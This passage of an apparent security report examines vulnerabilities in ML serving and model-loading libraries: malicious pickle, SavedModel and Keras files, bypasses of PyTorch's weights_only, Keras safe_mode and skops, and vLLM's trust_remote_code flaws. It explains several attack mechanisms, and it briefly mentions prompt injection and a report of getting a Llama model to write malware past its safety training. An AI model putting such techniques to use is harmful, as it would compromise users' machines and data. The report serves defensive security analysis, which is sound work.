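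The advisory attributes the vulnerability to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0. PyTorch's release notes confirm that this version stopped validating sparse tensors when loading them from external storage, but list the change under performance improvements, not among the changes that could break existing programs. A later vLLM advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-MCMC-2M55-J8JJ* (2026), says validation has been off by default since about version 2.0. Probably both are right, and PyTorch had long left its general check off but still validated tensors loaded from files until 2.8.0.

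Under the CVE Program's rule, the flaw was vLLM's, because vLLM could have used the loader securely by turning the check on, and the record names only vLLM. However, upgrading PyTorch could make a previously safe loading call unsafe without any change to vLLM's code, and a developer would have needed to read a very long list of changes closely to notice.

The first fix, version 0.11.1, only turned the feature off by default, so an operator who upgraded and then enabled it was still exposed. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers the exposure that remained between the two releases. NVD's analysts scored it 7.5, counting only a loss of availability, while GitHub assumed in its advisory that an attacker could also steal and alter data.

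Red Hat, which ships vLLM in one of its products, rated the original flaw important instead of moderate. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* justifies this partly on the grounds that the attacker needs no login, but the score on the same page assumes a low-privileged account. The rating seems right either way, since memory corruption in a server that takes requests from strangers is among the most serious flaws of this kind.

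### Small requests that need a great deal of memory

A sparse tensor can do harm even when every position in it is valid. For example, a tensor with a declared shape of 10 million rows by 10,000 columns may store only one value, at the first position. The shape and the position each take two 8-byte numbers and the value takes 4 bytes, for a total of 36 bytes, or perhaps a few hundred when saved as a PyTorch file. The full array has 100 billion elements, which at 4 bytes each need about 373 GiB, so a server that tries to expand the tensor will run out of memory.

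vLLM now calculates the expanded size first and refuses anything above 2 GiB. A client who sends 8,192 rows of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each needs only 64 MiB, so honest users are unlikely to notice the limit. Compressed media pose a similar problem, and vLLM has limits for them too.

| What the client sends or requests | vLLM's default limit |
|---|---|
| A media file at a web address | 256 MB downloaded |
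| An image | About 179 million pixels, or some 680 MB in memory |
| An audio file | 25 MB compressed and 600 seconds long |
| Audio after decoding | 256 MiB |
| Embeddings after expansion | 2 GiB |
| Answers to one request | 16,384 |

Audio needs several limits because an attacker can falsify its length. A program calculates duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header. If an attacker sets that rate to ten times its true value, a 100-minute recording appears to last ten minutes. The limit on decoded bytes catches this because it does not depend on the sample rate in the header.

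The limit of 16,384 answers stops a client from asking for a billion at once, but it is far more than most people need. vLLM's maintainers suggest 64 or 128 for a public server.

### When a crash counts as a vulnerability

vLLM's maintainers treat an attack that exhausts memory as a security problem. Other maintainers facing the same attack might not.

| Policy | A request or model uses up memory or time | The program crashes |
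|---|---|---|
| **TensorFlow, older** | Not a vulnerability if TensorFlow stops with a clean error | Vulnerability |
| **TensorFlow, present** | Not a vulnerability if a model causes it | No general rule for crashes caused by end users' data |
| **llama.cpp server** | Ordinary bug | Ordinary bug, unless the flaw allows more than a crash |
| **vLLM** | Vulnerability, usually moderate | Vulnerability, usually moderate |

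An operation that repeats a tensor can easily require more memory than the machine has. TensorFlow's older policy treated this as a vulnerability in TensorFlow if TensorFlow itself crashed. If TensorFlow reported an error and the service around it then crashed, the policy placed the vulnerability in the service.

The differences make some sense given what each program is for. vLLM is meant to serve many people at once, so a server that stops answering defeats its purpose. llama.cpp often runs on the user's own computer, where the user can recover from a crash by restarting the program. Volunteers also have to read the reports.

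llama.cpp's exclusion has an awkward side effect, though. Somebody who finds that a strange request crashes the server may not know whether the same fault could do worse. The n_discard bug would have looked like a mere crash to anyone who did not examine where the server was writing. llama.cpp's maintainers want bugs outside their scope reported as public issues, so a finder who misjudges such a crash could publish a serious flaw before a fix exists.

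Even people who count denial of service as a vulnerability disagree about how serious it is. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) describes how a vLLM user with an account could add an option that made the server process a very long text at once, making everyone else wait until it finished. The advisory rates this moderate, in line with vLLM's policy. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* covers a single oversized web request that exhausts vLLM's memory. Red Hat rates it important because one message from someone without an account stops the whole service. Red Hat's rating is more useful to a company whose customers depend on the server.

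### Inputs that only change the answer

Some hostile inputs produce harmful results even though the library works correctly. A farmer's rival could alter a photograph so that the plant model classifies a healthy leaf as diseased. An attacker can use *prompt injection* against a language model, writing text that the model follows in place of its operator's instructions. No repair to the library would change the result in either case.

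The PyTorch and llama.cpp maintainers leave defending against prompt injection to the user. They advise testing how the model reacts to it and filtering the model's inputs, and they do not accept it as a vulnerability in their software. The same seems true of vLLM in practice. The *vllm-project / vllm* page on huntr, a site where researchers report flaws, lists as "not applicable" a March 2026 report about getting a Llama model to write malware despite its safety training.

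A prompt can also break the library, and then the ordinary rules apply. Language models use special tokens, markers with a fixed meaning, such as one that shows where an image belongs. According to a record in the security tracker of NixOS, another Linux distribution, vLLM treated ordinary text that spelled out such a marker as the marker itself. It then looked for an image that nobody had sent, and the process handling the request stopped. vLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.20.0, and the record gives it a score of 6.5.

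## Model files that contain code

Maintainers who promise that their library can safely load untrusted photographs rarely promise the same for untrusted models. A photograph file only describes colours, so an image decoder that does anything except produce pixels has a bug. Many model formats can also hold instructions, and a library that runs them is working as intended, even if an attacker wrote them. Pickle, SavedModel and Keras's Lambda layers each hold instructions in a different way.

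### How a pickle file calls a function

Pickle stores a Python object as a series of opcodes, which are instructions for rebuilding it. The loader follows them in order and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack, a pile it adds to and takes from at the top. Most opcodes do simple things, such as create a number or add an item to a list. But some import a function by name from any Python module on the machine, and others take a function and its arguments from the stack and call it. At the last opcode, the loader returns whatever is on top of the stack.

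Harmless files use these opcodes too. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a tensor's numbers in a separate file. The library's programmer adds a `__reduce__` method to the tensor class that returns the file's name and a function for reading the file. Pickle saves the name and a reference to the function, and on loading it calls the function to get the numbers back.

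An attacker can name a different function in the same place, such as one that runs a shell command. The command runs with the loading program's permissions, before the developer's code receives a model. The rest of the file can contain a working plant model, so the developer may notice nothing.

A pickle file can call a dangerous function without importing it by name, because pickle also lets a file refer to a function by a number, which the loading program looks up in a registry. Qin and colleagues found that a file can first alter the registry so that a harmless-looking number refers to the function that runs shell commands. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, missed all their test files of this kind.

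### How a SavedModel reads and writes files

A TensorFlow SavedModel stores its computation as a graph of operations, and that graph cannot contain arbitrary Python code. TensorFlow has an operation that calls Python, but it cannot be saved with the model. The operations that can be saved include some that list the files in a folder, read a file or write one.

*Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes test models that read or wrote files. One returned the contents of a file called secret.txt as its prediction. Another added 2 to its input, as a harmless model might, but also wrote a file to the disk. Many real services return only a category, such as the name of a disease, so their output can't contain a whole file. For such services, HiddenLayer built an image model that leaks a file one byte at a time in response to particular pictures.

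Letting a model write files is usually more dangerous than letting it read them. *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, by the security company JFrog, describes a model that overwrites the list of keys allowed to log in to a machine, which gives the attacker complete control of it.

TensorFlow's maintainers could not simply remove these operations, because many legitimate models use them, for example to read input data from a path the user supplies. JFrog therefore advises checking which paths a model uses before deciding that it is malicious.

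### How a Keras Lambda layer stores Python

A Lambda layer lets a developer put a small Python function inside a neural network, for example to rescale the colours of a photograph. Keras saves the function with the model as bytecode, the compiled form that the Python interpreter executes, and turns it back into a function when it loads the model. Because the function is ordinary Python, it can do anything Python can do, and its author does not need to find a suitable TensorFlow operation.

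HiddenLayer's researchers wrote a script that adds a Lambda layer to an existing HDF5 model, and found that loading the altered model was enough to run their code. They also found a file named exploit.h5 that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking site, on 25 December 2022. Its Lambda layer only printed "INFECTED", so the file was probably a test. Keras has since added a safe mode meant to refuse such code by default.

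### On loading or on the first prediction

| Format | What can run on loading | What can run during a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Pickle** | Any function the file names | Code that the file changed or installed while loading |
| **SavedModel** | Operations that the author set to run on loading | The rest of the graph |
| **Keras Lambda layer** | The stored function, usually once, while Keras works out the shape of the layer's output | The stored function, every time |

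HiddenLayer's SavedModels read and wrote files only when someone ran them. JFrog describes the danger as coming from loading a model, but its examples also put the file operations in the function that computes predictions. Loading a SavedModel may still be unsafe, because TensorFlow's older interface lets the model's author define operations that run during loading, normally to fill in variables and tables.

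When the code runs affects how a developer should test a stranger's model. If the plant company's developer loads a SavedModel in an empty virtual machine, sees nothing suspicious and moves it to the web server, the harmful part may run there for the first time, with access to the company's passwords and network. A trial prediction helps, but the harmful part may run only on a particular input. Even a permanent sandbox cannot protect the data the model processes. PyTorch's maintainers advise against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox.

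In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) present ModelShield, which loads a model, runs it on a made-up input such as a random image, and records the requests made to the operating system at both stages. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. It had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. The true number of malicious models may be higher, because a random image will not trigger code that runs only on a specific one.

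### A checkpoint value that becomes a file path

The author of a TensorFlow checkpoint supplies only values and no program, but the developer's own program can still do harm with those values.

For example, the plant company might store the name of a text file listing diseases as a variable in the model, because each version of the model has its own list. When the website starts, its program restores the checkpoint, opens that file and shows the contents to visitors. A stranger's checkpoint could contain the path of a password file instead, and the website would then publish the passwords. If the program wrote to the path, the stranger could choose which file it overwrote. TensorFlow's maintainers warn that such a checkpoint could lead to arbitrary reading, writing or execution, and that network addresses carry the same risk.

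TensorFlow has no bug to fix here, since it restored exactly the value in the file. The mistake is in the company's program, which could have kept the file name in its own code or accepted only names from a fixed list. So the maintainers say that the risk of an untrusted checkpoint depends on the code that uses it. In a program that only multiplies the values, a hostile checkpoint would normally just produce bad predictions.

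### How common these files are

Pickle is by far the most common of the three on public hubs, but estimates of its share vary widely. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files, identified by extension, in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues' figure of 9.3% covers similarly popular repositories, but only recently created ones.

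To identify files that need pickle, Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results where these existed and tested the remaining files, for instance by trying to load them in an isolated container. Of 10,125 files with a suspicious extension, 580 did not need pickle. Counting by extension therefore overstates the total only slightly, and most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the age of the repositories. Most new models don't use pickle, but older models that do remain popular.

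According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. But Kellas and colleagues found that about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered the model in the weights-only safetensors format, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

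SavedModels and Lambda layers must be rare among new uploads, though neither study counted them. TensorFlow and Keras models of every kind made up only 0.8% (roughly 1,200) of the models that Ali and Case scanned. Attackers also seem to prefer pickle. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used it, and that nobody had observed a real attack through a SavedModel.

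### The argument that models are programs

TensorFlow's maintainers write that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to running untrusted code", and the policy that came with PyTorch 2.6.0 has almost the same sentence. Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security* extends the principle to loading a model and states that responsibility for security "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization". Spark's maintainers say that libraries can offer safeguards but cannot guarantee safety with arbitrary models from other people.

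The argument behind these statements has five steps:

1. The format is meant to express programs, because some models cannot be described without them.
2. A user who loads or runs a model in that format is therefore asking the library to carry out its author's program.
3. The program has the same permissions as the process that runs it, so it can already read the user's files or start other programs.
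4. A bug in the library that lets the program do these things by another route gives its author nothing new.
5. The bug is therefore not a vulnerability in the library, and protection has to come from outside, by choosing trustworthy authors or using a sandbox.

Google's security staff applied the same reasoning when HiddenLayer reported its file-writing models. They decided the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug and recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox. HiddenLayer replied that not everybody will do so. That is surely true and a good reason to worry about users, but it does not refute Google's reasoning, because the models used TensorFlow's file operations as intended.

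### Where the argument is weaker

The argument works well for SavedModel. A company may want to run a model on a server without Python or the original source code, so the file has to contain the whole computation.

The fourth step still needs care here, because reading and writing files is less than full control of a process. The difference hardly matters on an ordinary machine. Ali and Case tested their system on four published attacks built from TensorFlow's own operations, including attacks that ran code and opened a shell. But if an operator has restricted which files and network addresses the process can reach, a memory error might let the model's author do something that the permitted operations could not. The TensorFlow maintainers sensibly advise users to treat an untrusted SavedModel as arbitrary code, but this does not prove that every bug is harmless.

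Most people who download a pickle file want only the learned numbers. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside the short list that PyTorch's restricted loading mode allows. The models in the other 84.6% did not need pickle's ability to call any function on the machine, but everyone who loaded them without the restriction was still exposed to it.

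Some models need more than the short list allows. Qin and colleagues mention the YOLO family of image-recognition models, which rebuild some of their parts with `getattr`, a general-purpose Python function that fetches any attribute of an object by name. `getattr` is also useful to attackers, so adding it to the list would weaken the protection for everyone else.

PyTorch's developers have partly moved away from the idea that a model file must be able to run code. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced that version 2.6 would use the restricted mode by default, calls ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe". In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation also took on safetensors as one of its projects (SecurityBrief, *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, 2026). For most weights, then, using a format that can express programs is a choice, often made for convenience, and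 maintainers and authors can choose a different format.

The second step assumes that users know they are running a program. People who run a downloaded script know this, but the name of a loading function suggests that it only reads data. PyTorch's documentation says that *torch.load* "loads an object" from a file, which sounds like opening a spreadsheet. A warning directly below tells users never to load data from an untrusted source, but it also calls the contents data.

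The warning probably protects PyTorch from the charge that it hid the danger, but a beginner who copies a loading command from a model's web page has hardly decided to trust the model's author. The current default makes that decision more explicit, since a developer must now write `weights_only=False` to let a file run code. The warning still applies to both settings, although PyTorch's maintainers wrote in their 2.6.0 policy that the restricted setting was "secure to our knowledge".

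## Loading modes that promise to refuse code

Suppose the plant company's developer downloads a checkpoint in which a stranger has hidden a shell command. If the developer loads it with `weights_only=False` and the command runs, PyTorch is working as documented. If the same command runs with `weights_only=True`, PyTorch has a vulnerability, because its maintainers have promised that this setting refuses code.

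A *restricted loader* is a loading mode that the library promises will refuse code. The promise makes the model file a defended input. It also makes memory errors matter more, because the attacker can no longer simply name a function to call.

Bandit, a tool that checks Python programs for security mistakes, has a rule (*B614*) that flags risky calls to `torch.load` and recommends `weights_only=True` as one of two safe alternatives. A developer who follows this advice may never see the limits that PyTorch's maintainers attach to the setting.

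### What each loader lets through

PyTorch's developers added the restricted mode in version 1.13, in November 2022. The original change, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, left it off by default. The mode replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one, whose source code in version 2.6.0 is PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. That reader works as follows:

1. When the file names a function or class, the reader looks the name up in a table instead of importing it.
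2. If the name is not in the table, loading stops with an error.
3. When the file asks to call a function, the reader checks again that the function is in the table.
4. When the file asks to set an object's attributes, the reader checks that the object's type is permitted.
5. Loading also stops at any pickle instruction that the reader does not support.

The table contains tensors, number types, a few containers such as sets, and the functions that rebuild tensors. PyTorch's developers left out NumPy's functions because they do not control that library. Users can add other names, except those from four modules that deal with the operating system and the Python interpreter.

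PyTorch began warning users about a new default in version 2.4 and changed the default in version 2.6. In the announcement, its developers mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked a large training cluster by, among other things, planting code in checkpoints. They expected the change to improve safety only "incrementally". According to *Serialization semantics*, a PyTorch guide to saving and loading, the new default does not apply to programs that supply their own pickle module.

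Keras added `safe_mode` in version 2.13, in 2023, and enables it by default. It stops Keras from turning the bytecode in a Lambda layer back into a function. The documentation, as quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, describes only this protection and limits it to the newer `.keras` format. But it also warns that disabling safe mode can lead to arbitrary code execution, so a reader would naturally conclude that leaving it on prevents arbitrary code execution.

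Hugging Face introduced skops in 2022 as a way to store scikit-learn models without pickle. A skops file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model's parts and their types. The user first gets a list of the file's untrusted types from skops, then reviews them and passes the approved ones to the loader. If the file contains any other untrusted type, loading fails. The user therefore makes part of the decision for every file, and this works only if the list matches what the loader will do.

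### Two failures of weights_only

CVE-2025-32434, published on 18 April 2025, describes a flaw that let a file run code even when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only=True`, the setting meant to prevent this. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, argued in the report, which OSV reproduces, that people rely on this setting because everyone knows `weights_only=False` is unsafe.

The advisory gives no technical details. The fix appears to stop `torch.load` from passing files in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for complete models, to a separate loader while the restriction is on. If so, the attack bypassed the restricted reader and its table of permitted names.

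Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the restriction the default. In all the affected versions, the restriction was optional, so the flaw exposed users who had turned it on for protection.

Some users could not easily upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who had to stay on that version had tried to copy ten changes from 2.6.0 and was getting test errors. Someone replied advising against the attempt, adding that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway. That is sensible advice, but people who load only files they trust hardly need a loader that promises to refuse hostile code.

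Zhou's second discovery, the checkpoint that declares one number of elements and contains another, became public as CVE-2026-24747 in January 2026, and version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive in which one pickle file describes the tensors and separate files hold their values, and the restricted reader did not check that the description matched the stored values. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists a second missing check. A file could apply the pickle instructions for setting dictionary entries to objects that were not dictionaries, which could corrupt memory.

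The second gap is visible in the 2.6.0 source code. The reader checks that an object is a list before adding an item to it, but it sets dictionary entries without checking the object first. The table of permitted names could not stop the attack, because the attack did not need a forbidden function.

It is less clear that the maintainers had promised to prevent this. On 27 October 2025, three months before the record appeared, they documented some limits in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The restriction does not protect against denial of service, and memory corruption "might still be possible", although the maintainers try to prevent it. They fixed the problem Zhou found, though they could have cited that sentence and called it a known limitation. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* describes it as a vulnerability without qualification.

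The maintainers also warned that a file can load successfully and still produce an object that corrupts memory later. Their example is a sparse tensor with positions outside its declared shape, the same kind of object that let clients attack vLLM. According to the current `torch.load` documentation, the restricted mode always checks these positions, even though this can be slow for large checkpoints. PyTorch's developers have therefore taken back some of the checking they had left to programs such as vLLM.

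### A loader without a safe setting

A `.pt2` file stores a model exported from PyTorch and is opened with a different function, `torch.export.load`. In March 2026, a researcher reported that this function has no argument for enforcing safe loading and that PyTorch can fall back to unrestricted pickle (ez-lbz, 2026, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*). Whoever writes the file can cause this fallback, either by specifying pickle in the file's settings or by triggering an error that makes PyTorch try again without the restriction.

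The case for calling this a vulnerability is weaker than for Zhou's two flaws. In its policy in version 2.6.0, PyTorch called `torch.load` secure when used with `weights_only=True`, but it made no such statement about `torch.export.load` and described models in general as programs. Unless PyTorch promises more in that function's own documentation, a user who loads a `.pt2` file lacks a safeguard but has not turned on one that then failed.

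A CVE record is still defensible. Since version 2.6, PyTorch users have had reason to expect restricted loading unless they opt out, and a silent fallback would surprise many of them. Under the CVE Program's rules, surprising, poorly documented default behaviour is a reason to issue a record.

VulDB, a company that runs its own vulnerability database, assigned this vulnerability the identifier CVE-2026-4538. PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.8, while OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* gives it 1.9. The two scores use different versions of the formula. The higher one also assumes a severe loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the lower one assumes a limited loss of each. If the file can run arbitrary code, the higher estimate is right.

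Both scores are also calculated for an attacker who already has an account on the machine and needs no action from any user. Neither condition fits an attack in which somebody downloads and opens a stranger's file. According to both entries, the project learned of the problem through a proposed code change and "has not reacted yet".

### The audit of Keras and skops

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano sorted the formats of the five libraries, then looked for flaws in Keras's safe mode and skops, the two loaders that restore a complete model and advertise safety. They reviewed the latest source code by hand, concentrating on the parts that make security decisions.

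Researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model run arbitrary code while it loaded. Until then, safe mode had no CVE records and skops had one.

| Loader | What went wrong | CVE record and score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keras** | The JSON could name almost any Python function as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 (7.3) | Version 3.9 imports only from a list of trusted modules |
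| **Keras** | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that switched safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 (8.6 each) | Keras accepts only objects of a type meant for saving, and bans several internal functions |
| **Keras** | The loader ignored `safe_mode=True` for older HDF5 files | CVE-2025-9905 (7.3) | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 files |
| **skops** | The loader checked an object's stated type but not which of its attributes the file fetched | CVE-2025-54413 (8.7) | Version 0.12.0 checks the attribute and shows it to the user |
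| **skops** | The loader checked one function name and called a different function | CVE-2025-54412 (8.7) | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
| **skops** | The tool that writes a model's descriptive page silently used a pickle-based loader if the file was not a ZIP archive | CVE-2025-54886 (8.4) | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

CVE-2025-1550 was the first record against Keras's safe mode. The JSON contained only text, but Keras looked up the function named in that text and called it. The attack did not need bytecode in a Lambda layer, the one thing safe mode was documented to block.

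The Keras team's first fix limited imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras itself. The researchers then used Keras's own functions to run code. Trusting whole modules was too permissive because a large library has functions that download files or change global settings. A researcher at JFrog independently found the part of this attack that downloads files, so the flaw has two records.

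The first two skops flaws undermined the user review that skops relies on. A careful user could read the list and approve it because it showed only harmless-looking types, but the loader would then do something else. The user had followed the instructions exactly, so these are clear vulnerabilities under the five questions. The skops maintainers worked with the researchers on the repairs.

The HDF5 flaw took the least skill to exploit and caused the most disagreement. Keras's documentation limited safe mode to the newer format, but a developer who passed `safe_mode=True` with an HDF5 file got no warning that the setting had no effect. Google's security staff, who coordinate reports for Google's open-source projects, closed the report as infeasible to fix. They wrote that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more, and conceded that its name may be poor.

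They also said that they did not speak for the Keras team. The researchers took the report to that team, which accepted it and extended safe mode to the old format. Google then issued a CVE record for the flaw it had declined to fix. The researchers therefore got two different answers about what the maintainers promise for the same setting. The Keras team's answer should count for more, because the team writes the documentation and the code.

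The researchers also tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch the attacks if the loaders failed. With the company's permission, they uploaded their test files several weeks after the records became public. Both files for the first two skops flaws were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, so the label was little evidence that a skops file was safe. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer were labelled "Unsafe".

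Fixes also take time to reach users. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the next two were from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### What the restriction costs

The stricter a loader is, the more legitimate files it rejects. Kellas and colleagues found that roughly 15% of pickle-only repositories contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted mode rejects. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month. The researchers counted 36 functions and classes that caused the rejections, many from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

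When PyTorch rejects a file, its error message suggests turning the restriction off or adding the missing function to the permitted names, in either case only if the user trusts what they are letting through. This is little help to somebody who used the restriction because they did not know whom to trust. Turning the restriction off is also quicker than approving names. PyTorch can list the names a file needs, but the list can miss types created only during loading, so a user may approve everything on it and still get an error.

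Some library developers turn off PyTorch's restricted mode for their users. The text-analysis library flair explicitly disables it because flair's models need functions that the mode does not permit. One flair model for finding names in English text has had over a million downloads. People who load it call flair's function and never see PyTorch's setting, so PyTorch's safer default does not protect them.

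Users can override flair with an environment variable that forces the restriction on every call to `torch.load`, but then the flair model will not load. PyTorch's guide recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, so some users cannot load their file without giving up the restriction.

### PickleBall's separate policy for each library

PyTorch uses one list of permitted names for everybody. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a research tool that generates a separate list for each library. They reasoned that a benign flair model should need only the names required to rebuild it, and that those names can be found from flair's source code.

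The analysis starts from the class of model that the user expects to load:

1. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns, and adds the types of that function's arguments to a queue.
2. If it does not, PickleBall permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
3. PickleBall then treats each class in the queue the same way until none are left.

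The result is a list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both when somebody loads a model.

Python programs can add attributes to an object at any time, so the analysis will miss some names that legitimate files contain. When PickleBall encounters an unlisted name, it therefore substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many of the missed names belong to data left over from training, such as optimiser settings, which a model does not need for predictions.

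The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They compared it with PyTorch's restricted mode and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelTracer monitors what a model does while it loads.

| Tool | Benign models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| **PyTorch's restricted mode** | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| **PickleBall** | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |
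| **ModelScan** | 236 (93.7%) | 75 |
| **ModelTracer** | 252 (100%) | 44 |

The two loaders stopped every attack but rejected many harmless models, while the scanners accepted more of the harmless models but missed attacks. PickleBall took between 9 and 30 seconds to analyse a library, and it has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. It slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

PickleBall's whole advantage over PyTorch's restricted mode comes from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two generations of YOLO. PyTorch's mode rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models but only 19 of 63 YOLO models, partly because YOLO files refer to the same component by inconsistent names. For the other 12 libraries, PyTorch's mode loaded every model, while PickleBall failed to load two.

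PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the models was designed to get past it. Nearly all of them came from Hugging Face, and the researchers built two themselves to fool scanners. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could try to combine them into something harmful, much as the Politecnico researchers did with Keras's own functions.

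The lists leave room for such attempts. The policy for the sentence_transformers library permits 61 functions and 1,087 imported names, but the benign models called only 2 functions and imported only 5 names. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack of this kind but leave open whether one is possible.

The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them, and for PyTorch's own components they reused the list from the restricted mode. PickleBall is not designed to prevent denial of service, and its protection depends on the library itself not being malicious.

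### Whether a partial promise is worth making

Google's security staff told Digregorio and colleagues at Politecnico that a truly safe mode for loading models "isn't really possible" in Python. If they are right, no library can provide the safety that the name `safe_mode` implies, and the setting may do harm because developers who have it may skip a sandbox they might otherwise have used. The researchers want maintainers to stop using words like "safe" and "secure" for these modes, and their survey of users suggests that such labels make people more confident.

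Keras's record supports this criticism. Keras documented the mode as blocking one kind of code in one file format, but the mode's name suggested much broader protection. For years, a user who read only the name would have been wrong to think it blocked code in old-format files, or in new-format files that used any of the other routes.

However, a promise also lets researchers hold maintainers to it. In February 2024, someone reported on huntr that a malicious Keras model could run code through a rarely used type of weights file. The report appears to have been rejected. Keras's developers fixed the problem in January 2025 without an advisory, so users couldn't know they needed the update. The Politecnico team later reported bypasses of safe mode, all of which led to fixes and public records. Both of Zhou's findings in PyTorch did too, but the report about the `.pt2` loader, which had no comparable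 promise, got no response for at least two weeks.

These few cases do not show that a promise is needed to get such flaws fixed. Keras's developers made the January 2025 repair without the pressure of a CVE record, and they extended safe mode to HDF5 files after Google's staff had said it was not a security boundary. The clearer benefit of a promise is that the repair becomes public, because a broken promise is much easier to recognise as a vulnerability than an unwelcome feature.

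These promises seem worth making if they are narrow. The name `weights_only` describes the kind of file the loader is for, whereas `safe_mode` describes an outcome that its maintainers cannot guarantee. PyTorch's list of limits is also a good model, because the maintainers acknowledge in it that memory corruption may still happen, and they still fixed it when it did. The plant company should leave the restriction on and still open a stranger's checkpoint in a sandbox first.

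## The setting that refuses code from a model's repository

The plant company's developer may never open a checkpoint directly, because it is easier to give a library the model's name on Hugging Face and have the library fetch everything. Transformers, the library Hugging Face maintains for this, has about 146 million downloads a month, according to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. Some of the files it fetches may be Python programs, which a restricted loader does not affect because they are not part of the checkpoint. A separate setting, `trust_remote_code`, controls whether they run.

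### How a configuration file can name a program

When the developer calls `from_pretrained` with the model's name, Transformers does roughly the following:

1. It downloads the configuration file, `config.json`, which names the model's type.
2. It looks for code that defines this type of model. Transformers includes code for hundreds of types. For any other type, the configuration can contain an `auto_map`, a list of Python classes that the model's author has written.
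3. If it needs one of those classes, it downloads the Python file and imports it, which runs the author's code.
4. It builds the model and fills in the weights.

Python code that a library fetches from a model's repository in this way is called *remote code*. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that an `auto_map` entry can include a repository name. That repository need not be the one the developer asked for.

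By default, `trust_remote_code` is False and Transformers should refuse to run code from a model's repository. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises setting it to True only for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read. Hugging Face's *Complete security policy with mentions of remote code* similarly says that users who turn the setting on should "always verify the content of the modeling files".

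Refusing remote code does not make the weights safe, because a pickle file can still call functions when it is loaded. The developers therefore also recommend safetensors, and users can make Transformers raise an error if a repository has no weights in that format. Someone who refuses remote code and loads only safetensors weights should get only numbers and settings from the repository, with Transformers' own code doing the computation.

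### Three ways around the refusal in vLLM

vLLM uses Transformers to read configurations, and an operator can set the same option when starting the server. Between December 2025 and March 2026, three flaws became public that let remote code run although the operator had refused it.

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in the vLLM function that reads a model's configuration. If the configuration had an `auto_map` entry, vLLM fetched the code it pointed to and ran it, even when the caller had explicitly passed `trust_remote_code=False`. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a harmless-looking model whose configuration points to a second repository containing the malicious code. A user could read every file in the first repository without seeing that code. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

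Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-22807, a flaw in the code that works out which class a model needs. vLLM passed every `auto_map` entry to a Transformers function that imports modules, without checking the operator's setting. This happened while the server was starting, so an attacker needed only influence over the model's repository or a local folder containing the model, not the ability to send requests to the server. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

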